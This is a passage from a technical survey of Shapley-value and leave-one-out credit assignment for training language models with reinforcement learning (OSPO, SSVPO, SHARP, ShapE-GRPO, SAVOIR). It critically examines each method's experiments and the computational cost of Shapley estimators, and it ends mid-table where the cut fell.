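The gain may have another explanation. In the formula, only the final query enters the game, so the reasoning tokens get zero attribution and therefore zero advantage. If the code follows the formula, proportional OSPO trains only the query, whereas GRPO also trains the reasoning. The experiments don't include a version of GRPO that trains only the query, which would show how much of the gain comes from the attributions.

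At smaller scales, Nath and colleagues also compared OSPO with PPO and with GRPO-λ, which varies a token's credit by its distance from the end of the response.

| H&M search | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.304 | 0.384 |
| Supervised | 0.306 | 0.390 |
| GRPO | 0.307 | 0.385 |
| GRPO-λ | 0.317 | 0.393 |
| PPO | 0.333 | 0.403 |
| OSPO, proportional | 0.361 | 0.422 |

OSPO outscores PPO by 0.028 and 0.019 without a value network. The standard errors are below 0.01, but they come from three evaluations of each trained model and exclude variation between training runs. The untrained models also score differently here than in the 7B comparison (0.304 instead of 0.348 for the 1.5B model, and 0.384 instead of 0.332 for the 3B model), so scores in the two tables are not directly comparable.

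### Testing with a different retriever

If a policy has learned the quirks of one retriever, its queries should do worse with another. For one dataset, Nath and colleagues trained the policy with one text-embedding model as the retriever and tested it with a second, and they swapped the two models for the other dataset.

| NDCG | ESCI, same | ESCI, different | H&M, same | H&M, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
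| Untrained 1.5B | 0.439 | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.216 |
| GRPO 7B | 0.418 | 0.226 | 0.379 | 0.184 |
| OSPO 7B, proportional | 0.522 | 0.369 | 0.436 | 0.190 |

(These figures are from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 0.301 for GRPO and 0.394 for OSPO on ESCI with the different retriever, and does not explain the discrepancy.)

On ESCI, OSPO keeps a clear lead whichever figures one uses. On H&M, its lead over GRPO shrinks from 0.057 to 0.006 with the second retriever, and the untrained 1.5B model beats both. The untrained model's score also falls by 0.132, so some of the drop reflects the second retriever's poorer fit to the fashion data. But OSPO falls further, from 0.088 ahead of the untrained model to 0.026 behind it. The H&M training appears to have taught the policy largely what the training retriever responds to, and an attribution computed with that retriever can measure only that.

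### How much the choice of coalitions matters

The ablation experiments varied the maximum length of the runs that OSPO could score. The results below are averages over small test batches during training on ESCI, so they are not comparable with the main results.

| Longest run (phrases) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.595 | 0.764 |

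Nath and colleagues conclude that moderate lengths work best, but their results support this only weakly. Limits of 12 and 16 allow the same runs of phrases in any query of up to 12 phrases. On H&M, where queries average about eight phrases, OSPO scored almost the same number of coalitions at both limits. Unless ESCI queries are much longer, the two settings are practically the same method, yet their scores differ by 0.17, which is more than OSPO's lead over GRPO. The main evaluations should be less noisy than these small batches, but without repeated training runs the size of the lead remains uncertain.

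With a limit of one phrase (the first column), the attribution for any query of three or more phrases is each phrase's score on its own, with no joint effects. This rule did better than limits of 4 and 12. On H&M it had the highest average over training and the lowest score at the end, though all eight averages were within 0.005 of one another. Most of the benefit might therefore come from knowing which phrases retrieve well by themselves.

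Nath and colleagues found a bigger effect when they dropped the requirement that phrases be adjacent. With a limit of eight phrases, NDCG fell to 0.113. They attribute this to incoherent queries and noisy estimates, but the number of coalitions per response also changed, from up to 96 without gaps to 16 with them.

Sixteen coalitions are far too few for a query with eight phrases, which has 256 possible coalitions. Estimating a phrase's attribution requires two sampled coalitions that differ only by that phrase. If OSPO keeps the empty and full coalitions and draws the other 14 at random, the sample contains fewer than four such pairs on average, so at least half of the phrases would typically have no estimate. Training would probably fail under those conditions even if a retriever could perfectly score queries with missing phrases.

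Reducing the number of responses per request from eight to two also lowered the best score from 0.782 to 0.250. In a group of two, GRPO's normalisation gives +1 to the better response and −1 to the worse one, however small the gap in their rewards, and gives both zero when they tie. Phrase attributions cannot correct this, because OSPO only redistributes the advantage that the group comparison produces.

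### Summaries and film reviews

On the customer-summary task, a language-model judge preferred OSPO's summary in 49.1% of comparisons and GRPO's in 42.5%, with the rest tied. The reported ties imply about 455 comparisons. The standard error of the 6.6-point gap is then about 4.5 points, so the two methods may be equally good. OSPO's lead over supervised training is much clearer, at 53.3% to 28.9%.

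One summary in the appendix shows how unstable the reward model's scores for partial texts can be. Its first five sentences together score 4.78. Adding the sixth, which rules out a swimsuit and a sporty top, lowers the score to −2.99. Adding the same sentence before the last six raises their score from 2.51 to 2.55. The sentence's contribution is therefore −7.77 in the first case and +0.04 in the second. The complete text scores 2.70, less than its first sentence alone, which scores 3.68. An average of such contributions is only as meaningful as the reward model's scores for unfinished text.

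Nath and colleagues also tested OSPO on GPT-2 models writing film reviews, using three random seeds. OSPO earned higher rewards than GRPO, GRPO-λ and DAPO (a GRPO variant with a different sampling scheme). However, GRPO had collapsed to nearly empty reviews by step 300, so OSPO's main comparison is again with a failed run.

### SSVPO

The Shapley value's average over orders is harder to justify for reasoning steps than for phrases in a shopping query, because phrases can appear in almost any order and steps usually can't. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless build their method, Sequential Shapley Value Policy Optimization (*SSVPO*), on reordering. Its players are the steps of a mathematical solution.

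Inspired by reinforcement learning with several agents that share a reward, SSVPO rearranges reasoning steps into alternative chains and measures what each step contributes to them. It uses an "insertion MDP", a decision process built around inserting steps into a chain. The resulting sequential Shapley values serve as a new baseline for the advantages. The paper gives proofs that the credits are fair and that the baseline is consistent with PPO. SSVPO also uses steps with zero credit to shorten the reasoning.

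On seven benchmarks, SSVPO outperformed GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, which use only the final reward, and *VinePPO* and *Segment Policy Optimization*, which assign credit within a response. The reported gains over "vanilla methods" are up to 11.6% in accuracy, 18.1% fewer tokens and a 1.6-fold improvement in reasoning efficiency. These are maximums, so the gain on a typical benchmark is unclear. The comparison with the last two methods is more relevant to Shapley values, because any improvement over them can't come merely from assigning credit within a response.

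### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Suppose a solution derives a formula in step *d* and uses it in step *u*. We can score a partial solution by the share of the policy's continuations that reach the right answer. Let this share be 0.2 with no steps, 0.6 after *d*, 0.2 after *u* alone, and 0.9 after *d* and then *u*. We can handle the order of the steps in several ways.

| Treatment of the order | *d* | *u* | Sum |
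|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order as written | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All orders of arrival, steps put back in the written order | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| All orders, steps left as they arrived, reversed solution scores 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| All orders, steps left as they arrived, reversed solution scores 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The second row is the ordinary Shapley value. Its removal rule deletes steps without moving them, so it requires scores for *u* without *d* but not for the two in reverse order. The last two rows reorder the text, and their credits add up to the average gain over both arrangements rather than the gain from the solution the policy wrote.

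In the last row, the derivation loses most of its credit because the average includes a solution the policy never wrote, in which the derivation comes too late to be useful. A policy that rarely produces the derivation needs a strong signal for it, but this treatment gives it the weakest one in the table. The effect is milder in the third row because the policy can recover from the wrong order, for instance by applying the formula again. A program that checks only the answer line would give every order the same score, since moving the earlier steps leaves the answer unchanged.

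The four rows measure different quantities, so none is simply a more accurate version of another. Zhang similarly argues that, for credit in general, changing the alternative action or how the policy continues changes the quantity being measured. *OrdShap*, an attribution method for sequence models, measures the effect of a feature's value separately from the effect of its position. For a reasoning step, this would separate the usefulness of the derivation itself from the effect of where it appears.

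Reordering makes more sense for steps that don't depend on each other. Suppose a proof needs two independent lemmas, and the score is 0.2 with neither, 0.3 with either one and 0.9 with both. Credited in the written order, the first lemma gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.6, but swapping the lemmas would swap the credits. Averaging over both orders gives each lemma 0.35, which better describes their roles in the proof.

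For training, though, there is a stronger case for crediting steps in the order they were written, even here. By the theorem of He and colleagues, a step's credit can be the expected score after it minus the expected score before it, and methods such as *VinePPO* estimate this difference. The first lemma rightly gets little credit, because the policy often fails to find the second lemma even after writing the first.

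Asymmetric Shapley values would be a compromise if they allowed every order that respects the dependencies between steps. The two lemmas could then appear in either order, but the conclusion that uses them would still come last. It is hard to find out which steps depend on which, because mathematical prose often leaves this implicit, and missing a dependency would allow impossible orders again.

### Steps with zero credit

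The null player axiom gives a basis for removing zero-credit steps to shorten a solution, but a step with zero credit may still help some chains. A step that raises the score of half the chains by 0.3 and lowers the score of the other half by 0.3 also averages zero, and removing it from a chain it helps would lower that chain's score.

The average can also miss repetition, one of the most common reasons a solution is too long. If a step appears twice and either copy raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6, the Shapley value gives 0.2 to each, so neither looks removable even though one of them is. In the written order, the second copy gets zero because the first has already raised the score. *SSVPO* reports token savings that suggest its credits identify some unnecessary steps, but ordinary Shapley values would be a poor tool for finding duplicates.

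### Other attributions for steps

*Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) introduces another attribution-based method, ACPO, which divides a solution into segments by meaning and estimates how much each contributes to the final outcome. ACPO also orders the training problems by difficulty and controls how varied the policy's outputs are, so an improvement in overall accuracy would not show how much the attributions helped.

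*SalaMAnder*, by Xin, Shen and colleagues, treats the mathematical expressions in a prompt's worked examples as players and uses Shapley values to describe how they help a model reason. These values could help someone choose better examples, but *SalaMAnder* doesn't use them to train the model.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) takes a more general approach based on causal inference. It divides the total causal effect of a sequence of actions among the actions and uses each action's share as its reward. The method is meant to distinguish skill from luck. In a small example with one skilful and one lucky path to success, it was the only method tested that gave more credit to the first action on the skilful path than to the first action on the lucky one. The paper studies reinforcement learning in general rather than language models, but the distinction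 also applies to reasoning, since a policy can reach the right answer by a sound argument or by a guess.

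## Crediting agents, turns and candidate answers

Many language-model systems divide a task among several agents, such as a planner that splits a question into smaller ones and workers that search the web or run code. The agents are often the same model with different instructions. Their joint answer earns a single reward, which doesn't show whether a failure came from the plan or from a worker.

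### Three ways to credit a team

When the players are agents, $v(S)$ is the reward the team would earn if only the agents in $S$ took part. The simplest credit ignores this game and copies the team's reward to every agent, much as GRPO copies a response's advantage to every token. Leave-one-out credit is the difference that one agent makes to the full team,

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The Shapley value instead averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble.

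Suppose two agents answer the same question correctly, and the team earns a reward of 1 if at least one agent is right. Removing either agent leaves the reward unchanged, so leave-one-out gives each of them 0. The Shapley value gives each of them one half, because an agent adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. The table compares this team with two others that also earn a reward of 1.

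| Team | Copied reward | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent is enough | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both agents are necessary | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only the first agent helps | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Both 0 and one half are defensible credits for each agent in the redundant pair. The zeros show that the team could do without either agent alone, but a developer who dropped both for having zero credit would lose the whole reward. The Shapley value of one half avoids that mistake, but each agent would also get one half if both were necessary.

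Leave-one-out has an advantage over Shapley values for training. If the other agents' behaviour stays fixed, the team's score without agent $i$ doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does. By the lemma of He and colleagues, subtracting that score therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, and it can remove noise from the other agents. A Shapley share also includes what an agent would achieve alone or in a smaller team, so it can favour a choice that is worse for the full team, as it favoured token C over token B in the earlier example.

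Leave-one-out and Shapley credit are both older than language models. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer used leave-one-out credit in multi-agent learning under the name "wonderful life utility", later commonly called "difference rewards". In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, which trains a network to estimate the team's return. It credits an agent's action with the estimated return for that action minus the average estimate over all the actions the agent could have taken. In 2020, Jianhong Wang and colleagues proposed Shapley Q-values, which divide an estimate of the team's return among the agents according to their Shapley values. For language models, Zhang lists C3 and CCPO as leave-one-out methods. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to set payments between self-interested agents.

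### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner and its workers together. All of them are the same model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, with a different prompt for each role. SHARP collects eight runs per question and gives agent $m$ in each run the reward

$$R_m = 0.9\,R_{\text{team}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{marginal},m} + 0.1\,R_{\text{tool},m}.$$

The team reward is 1 if the planner's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and every agent receives it. The tool term measures how many of the agent's own tool calls were valid. (The paper's formula averages over the calls, but its pseudocode adds them up, which would pay an agent for making more calls.)

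A worker's marginal term is the team reward minus the reward after SHARP masks that worker. This is leave-one-out credit, although the paper presents it as an approximation to the Shapley value. The two are the same if a run has only one worker and the planner is always present. With two redundant workers, SHARP gives each a marginal credit of 0.

SHARP never removes the planner. To get the planner's marginal term, it sets negative worker credits to zero, averages the credits of the planner's workers, and multiplies the result by a constant. A harmful worker therefore lowers the planner's credit no more than a useless one does.

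SHARP then normalises the rewards separately for each agent, comparing planners with planners and workers with workers. Suppose a worker takes part in four runs. The first two succeed, but only the first would have failed without the worker. Without the tool term, the worker's rewards are 1.8, 0.9, 0 and 0, which become advantages of 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. With the copied team reward alone, the advantages would be 1, 1, −1 and −1.

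Two published case studies show how SHARP simulates an absent worker. In one, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A browsing worker reports 92%, and the planner gives that answer. SHARP then hides the worker's report and has the planner answer again. The planner notes that the tool's response is masked and gives the wrong answer, 85%, from memory. The worker therefore receives a credit of 1.

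The other question asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reports that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answers accordingly. Without the report, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican". The paper presents this worker as harmful, so the checker must have accepted "Democratic-Republican" and rejected the other answer. The worker was right, since the Democratic-Republican Party emerged only in the 1790s. Its credit of −1 correctly reflects the report's effect on the checker's verdict, but penalises an accurate report.

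The closest baseline is MATPO, which also trains a planner and workers but gives them only a copy of the team reward. Both methods were trained on 5,975 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts, and on no data from the other three benchmarks.

| Method (Qwen3-8B) | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner and workers | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
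| Single agent with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP scores highest on all four benchmarks, but its average lead over MATPO is 1.75 points. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% and 14.05% are relative to the average single-agent and multi-agent baselines, and both averages include untrained systems. On MuSiQue, SHARP leads MATPO by 3.76 points. The test set has 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the table includes no margins of error.

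In an ablation on MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 without the marginal terms, 47.60 with only the planner's term, 48.00 with only the workers' terms and 50.76 with both. The paper attributes the gain to training both roles together. That may be right, but the differences of 0.6 and 1.0 points from adding one role's terms alone amount to one or two questions. The version without marginal terms scores the same as MATPO, so either it is MATPO or the tool term and the separate normalisation added nothing to accuracy.

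The paper also counts how often worker calls had positive credit (useful) or negative credit (harmful). SHARP raised the useful share from 11.03% to 12.96% and lowered the harmful share from 5.48% to 4.40%. Some of these labels are probably noise, because the planner's second answer can differ from its first by chance. A worker with no influence would then look useful about as often as harmful, so the gap between the two shares, which grew from 5.6 to 8.6 percentage points, is more informative. The remaining 83% of calls under SHARP had zero credit. The paper suggests that many of these may be redundant or neutral, but leave-one-out also gives zero credit to two workers who find the same decisive fact.

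### When the other agents can react

SHARP's mask leaves the other agents' messages in place, which can hide a worker's influence. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The first worker finds the director's name, the planner asks a second worker where that person was born, and the second worker finds the city. If SHARP masks only the first worker's report, the later messages still contain the name and the city. The planner can still answer, so the first worker gets no credit for finding the name, even though the later steps depended on it. The score computed without the first worker's report still depends on what that worker found, which violates the condition that made leave-one-out safe for training.

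Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) proposed a different removal rule in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* They replay the original run up to the removed agent's first turn. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the removed agent either does nothing or is replaced by a frozen reference model. In the film example, removing the first worker would force the planner to find the director's name some other way, and the worker would get credit if that failed.

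Yang and colleagues score every coalition this way and compute full Shapley values. Their example has three agents: a planner, a database agent and an analyst. A judge model labels each message by whether it advanced its agent's overall contribution, and the method uses these labels to divide each agent's credit among its messages. If an agent's credit is negative, the messages that advanced its harmful contribution receive the largest penalties.

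The method uses Shapley values only for successful runs. For failures, it looks for the first error and builds preference pairs that favour later attempts to repair it. Some earlier methods for single agents treat every step after the first error as wrong, which in a team would penalise an agent for correcting another agent's mistake. Shapley values could also have assigned blame in some failures. If one agent would have succeeded alone but a second agent's interference made the team fail, their Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively.

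The Shapley value splits the credit equally between two agents that duplicate each other's work. Yang and colleagues write that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit, but that is true of leave-one-out. They also write that the agents' credits sum to the system's reward. This holds only if the empty coalition scores 0, and here the empty coalition is a team of frozen reference models, which may score more than 0. Their proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

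### When only the best answer counts

The Shapley value is much easier to apply when a model offers several answers and the user needs only one good one. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats the candidate answers in one response as players. The value of a coalition, or set of candidates, is the score of its best member, so every coalition's value can be computed from the individual scores. Removing a candidate just means leaving it out, because each candidate's score doesn't depend on the others.

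Suppose three candidates score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three reach a score of 0.2, so they split that amount equally. Two candidates reach 0.5 and split the next 0.3. Only the best one reaches 0.9, so it gets the last 0.4 to itself:

$$\phi_{0.2}=\tfrac{0.2}{3}=0.067,\qquad \phi_{0.5}=0.067+\tfrac{0.3}{2}=0.217,\qquad \phi_{0.9}=0.217+0.4=0.617.$$

The credits add up to 0.9. ShapE-GRPO multiplies each credit by the number of candidates, so that the scaled credits average to the set's score, and then applies GRPO's usual normalisation.

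| Candidate's score | GRPO | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.617 | 1.85 |

Under GRPO, the two weaker answers get credit for the strong one. If sets for this prompt score 0.7 on average, GRPO encourages all three candidates, whereas ShapE-GRPO encourages only the best. Any reasoning outside the candidates still receives the set's full score.

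Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. For summaries of scientific papers (ACLSum), GPT-5.2 scored each candidate. For data-science code (DS-1000), a set of candidates scored 1 if at least one program passed the tests. For film recommendations, the score was the user's Netflix rating, from 1 to 5. They also tested a winner-takes-all rule that rewards only the best candidate.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
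|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Code | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with user history | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without history | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

ShapE-GRPO is best on every task. On the film task with user history, it levelled off after about 160 training steps, while GRPO took about 240 and fluctuated more. One reason may be that ShapE-GRPO can learn from prompts on which every set succeeds, whereas GRPO makes no update on them because the rewards are identical. For example, if each set has two correct programs out of four, ShapE-GRPO gives the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

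The comparison lacks a simpler baseline that rewards each candidate with its own score. In this game a better candidate always has a Shapley value at least as high as a worse one, so individual scores would rank the candidates the same way. Much of the gain may come from scoring candidates separately, and these results can't show what the Shapley formula adds.

The formula can also discourage variety, even though variety is one of the method's aims. Ai and colleagues give the example of a traveller near Seattle who is offered three national parks. Replacing one park with a factory tour would help people who dislike the outdoors, although the tour is less popular.

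ShapE-GRPO can favour repeating a method even when a different one would help the set solve more problems. In an invented example, the first of two candidate programs uses a method that works on 60% of problems. The second can repeat that method or use another that works only on a different 10%. Repeating gives the set a 60% success rate, and varying gives it 70%. But repeating earns the second candidate a reward of 1 on 60% of problems, an average of 0.6, while the other method earns it 2 on 10% of problems, an average of 0.2. The update therefore favours repetition, and GRPO's normalisation doesn't reverse this if the policy makes each choice equally often. Leave-one-out and the plain set score would both favour the other method. Ai and colleagues tell the model to write distinct candidates, which should limit the problem.

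### Turns in a conversation

In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang describes a wave of turn-level methods for agents, but few of them seem to use Shapley values. Turn-level credit is uncommon in work on teams of agents. In a second survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) tagged 84 works on multi-agent systems and related topics, of which 23 attach rewards or credit to agents and only five to turns.

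The main Shapley method for conversation turns is SAVOIR, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026). It trains a model to negotiate, persuade and cooperate in SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social scenarios. SAVOIR treats each of the model's utterances in a finished dialogue as a player. To score a coalition of utterances, it keeps only those utterances and the partner's replies to them, lets two models continue the conversation to its end, and has an evaluator grade the result. It does this twice for each of up to 200 coalitions, then estimates the Shapley values with KernelSHAP.

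SAVOIR rescales the values in each dialogue to a range of 0 to 10 and trains a reward model to predict them. It then uses that reward model to train the policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with GRPO. In one worked example, the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The last utterance gets the lowest possible score even though it helped a little. In a dialogue where every utterance did harm, the least harmful one would get a 10.

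On 14 hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR scored 7.18 out of 10 for achieving the model's goals. Sotopia-RL, which asks a language model to divide the credit, scored 6.68. SAVOIR's lead shrank to 0.10 points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner. Five expert annotators found SAVOIR's credit fairer in 67.1% of comparisons and the baseline's in 15.7%.

In an ablation, scoring each utterance by its own continuations, without the Shapley formula, gave 6.89, and using Shapley values without continuations gave 6.96. But Feng and colleagues describe the second version as using the original dialogue's final score as the value of a coalition. If every coalition has the same value, removing an utterance changes nothing, and all the Shapley values are equal. Either the description omits something, or that version tests little more than a uniform reward.

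### Why a tool-use turn is harder to remove

As of October 2026, no published method seems to train a language model on Shapley values for individual tool-use turns. Removing a turn is harder than removing a sentence from a finished answer, which a reward model can rescore because it needs only the text. A tool call may have edited a file or sent a message, and deleting the call from the transcript doesn't undo that. If the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests, scoring the run without that call requires restoring the files and rerunning the tests.

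Later turns also use information from earlier ones. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits the right line and passes the tests. If we delete the first turn and replay the edit, the tests still pass, so reading the file gets no credit. If we instead let the agent continue freely without that turn, it will probably read the file next and succeed anyway. The first turn again gets almost no credit, although the agent probably couldn't have found the right line without reading the file.

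An exact rerun may be impossible because, for example, a live website may have changed since the original run. Zhang distinguishes feeding the old text back to the model from restoring the model's internal state and from restoring the outside environment. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical reruns to measure how much their results vary before attributing a difference to the removed turn.

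In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems by replacing an action with one sampled from a baseline policy and resampling whatever changes as a result. They tested this in three small simulated environments, which a program can rerun from any state. *AgentSHAP* (2025) treats the available tools, rather than the turns, as the players and runs the agent from the start with different sets of tools. This requires no edits to a finished run, but it measures a tool's overall usefulness, so it can't identify which call mattered.

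*VETTA* (2026) trains one value estimate for whole turns and another for the tokens within them, then combines the resulting advantages in a PPO update. Because it assigns credit without removing turns, it avoids rerunning the environment for each one, but the credit again depends on how well a network predicts the final reward.

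## What the attributions cost to compute

An exact Shapley value uses the score of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. A search query with eight phrases has 256, which OSPO's retriever could score in about a second. SCAR's summaries are 53 tokens long, so with tokens as players each summary has about $9\times10^{15}$ coalitions, which would take about 285,000 years to score at a millisecond each.

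### Why there is no general shortcut

Some games have a formula for Shapley values that avoids listing the coalitions. ShapE-GRPO, for example, only needs to sort the candidate answers by score. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) showed in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* that if a coalition's value is the sum of weights on pairs of its members, each player's Shapley value is half the total weight of the pairs that include that player.

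Such a shortcut is unlikely to exist in general. Deng and Papadimitriou also proved that computing Shapley values is #P-complete for weighted majority games, in which each player has a weight and a coalition scores 1 if its members' total weight reaches a threshold. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, and computer scientists generally believe that no fast method for them exists. A single artificial neuron with a threshold computes the same function as a weighted majority game, so the difficulty already arises for networks far simpler than a reward model.

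*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) studies the version of SHAP that averages over random replacements for absent features. If the features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. That is easy for linear regression and decision trees but #P-hard for logistic regression. If the features depend on one another, as words do, the problem can be hard even for trivial models.

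If a method can only query the scorer, it must query every coalition to guarantee exact Shapley values. Every coalition has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so a change in the score of a skipped coalition would change the correct answer.

### Sampling orders of arrival

These results concern exact values, and good estimates are much easier to compute. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) described the basic method in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*. The method draws a random order of the players, adds them one at a time to the empty coalition, and scores the text after each addition. Each player's estimate is its average contribution over the sampled orders. Each order of $n$ players takes $n$ scorings, plus a single scoring of the empty coalition that all orders share.

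If every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error after $m$ orders:

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence for a single token's Shapley value requires about 2,950 token orders, or about 156,000 scorings of a 53-token summary. Extending this guarantee to all 53 tokens at once requires about 6,100 orders, or about 325,000 scorings.

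The bound covers the worst case, in which contributions jump between −1 and 1. If a token's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 62 orders are enough, or 3,300 scorings. But an error of 0.05 is large for a single token, since SCAR's summaries averaged a score of 4.35, or 0.08 per token. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 25 times as many orders.

Attributions may not need to be as accurate for training as for explanation. If the estimates are unbiased, their errors tend to average out over thousands of responses, so a developer could use just a few orders per response. Even with a single order, the credits add up to exactly the right total. Averaging works less well if the method transforms the estimates before using them. The softmax that Koo and colleagues apply and OSPO's division by the sum of the attributions both introduce bias.

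### Regression and paired coalitions

Sampling the orders in which players join uses each new score for only two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. KernelSHAP instead draws separate coalitions and fits a linear model to their scores, so each score helps to estimate every player's value. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) compared this estimator with their own unbiased version and found that the original has negligible bias and much lower variance. They also showed how to estimate the uncertainty in its results, so a program can stop sampling once the values are accurate enough.

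Their other improvement is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, the players it leaves out. Applying the same idea to orders, by pairing each order with its reverse, shows why this helps. Suppose two tokens have a joint effect of 0.1. The token that arrives second gets all of it, so averaging an order and its reverse gives each token exactly half, as the Shapley value requires. One order and its reverse therefore give exact Shapley values if the score contains only individual and pairwise effects. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, proved this for both the order-based and the regression-based methods.

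Averaging the written order and its reverse still leaves some error in the "I like apples" table. It gives 0.35, 0.55 and 1.20, compared with Shapley values of 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167. The whole difference comes from the 0.2 bonus for having all three tokens. "Like" is in the middle both times, so it never completes the sentence and gets none of the bonus. For a 53-token summary, such a pair of orders takes 106 scorings.

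### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP (2025) modifies KernelSHAP to draw coalitions of all sizes equally often, instead of concentrating on very small and very large ones. It guarantees a fit close to the best possible one with a number of scorings that grows only as $n\log n$. The error in the Shapley values still depends on how far the scores are from linear.

Other estimators rely on only a few groups of words usually interacting. Words such as "not" and "bad" affect the score jointly, but most of the 1,378 pairs and 23,426 triples in a 53-token text have little joint effect. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask, then identifies the few large interactions from the resulting scores. *ProxySPEX* (Butler and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to the scores of randomly masked texts and extracts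 the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX. Dividing each interaction evenly among its words then gives the Shapley values.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with paired coalitions. Shapley values depend only on the difference between each coalition's score and its complement's, so the estimator models only those differences.

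These methods seem well suited to film reviews or summaries, where most effects involve a few words. They are less suited to long arguments. In the ten-step proof where every step is necessary, only one of the 1,024 coalitions scores above zero, and a method that learns from random masks would probably never sample it. None of the training methods in the earlier sections uses these newer estimators, so their value for training is untested.

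### Owen values

SCAR and the method of Koo and colleagues reduce the computation by using Owen values, which consider only the orders that keep each group together. If "I" and "like" form a group, four of the six orders remain, because the other two put "apples" between them.

Citing a 2009 paper by López and Saboyá, Koo and colleagues write that Owen values "provably produce the same solution" as Shapley values, but their own three-token table contradicts this.

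| Token | Shapley value | Owen value, "I like" grouped | Owen value, "like apples" grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.317 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| like | 0.617 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| apples | 1.167 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

The difference again comes from the three-way bonus of 0.2. The Owen value first divides it equally between the groups, so with "I like" grouped, "apples" gets 0.1 and the other two tokens get 0.05 each. The Owen and Shapley values divide individual and pairwise effects the same way. The statement would be true if the Owen values were averaged over all three ways of pairing two tokens, because that average is the Shapley value, but an actual calculation uses only one grouping.

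Nesting the groups reduces the computation. Suppose a balanced tree splits 64 tokens into halves, quarters and so on down to single tokens. Reaching any one token takes six splits, and at each split the half without the token is either entirely present or entirely absent. This leaves $2^6=64$ contexts in which to measure that token's contribution, instead of $2^{63}$. With $N$ tokens, each token has about $N$ contexts, so the total computation grows as $N^2$.

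This count applies to a fairly balanced tree. If each split separates only one token from the rest, the tokens at the bottom have as many contexts as under the full Shapley value. A single layer of groups doesn't make the computation quadratic either. With 49 tokens in seven groups of seven, each token still has 4,096 contexts.

The choice of tree also affects the credit. Suppose a tree splits the ten-step proof into halves of five steps, each half into groups of two and three, and each group of three into one and two. All ten steps are equally necessary, so the Shapley value gives each 0.1, but this tree gives six of them 0.125 each and the other four 0.0625 each.

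The table compares the number of reward-model passes each method needs for one 53-token response. The first row covers two methods from earlier sections that need only the usual scoring pass.

| Method | Passes per response |
|---|---|
| Attention-based credit, RED | 1 |
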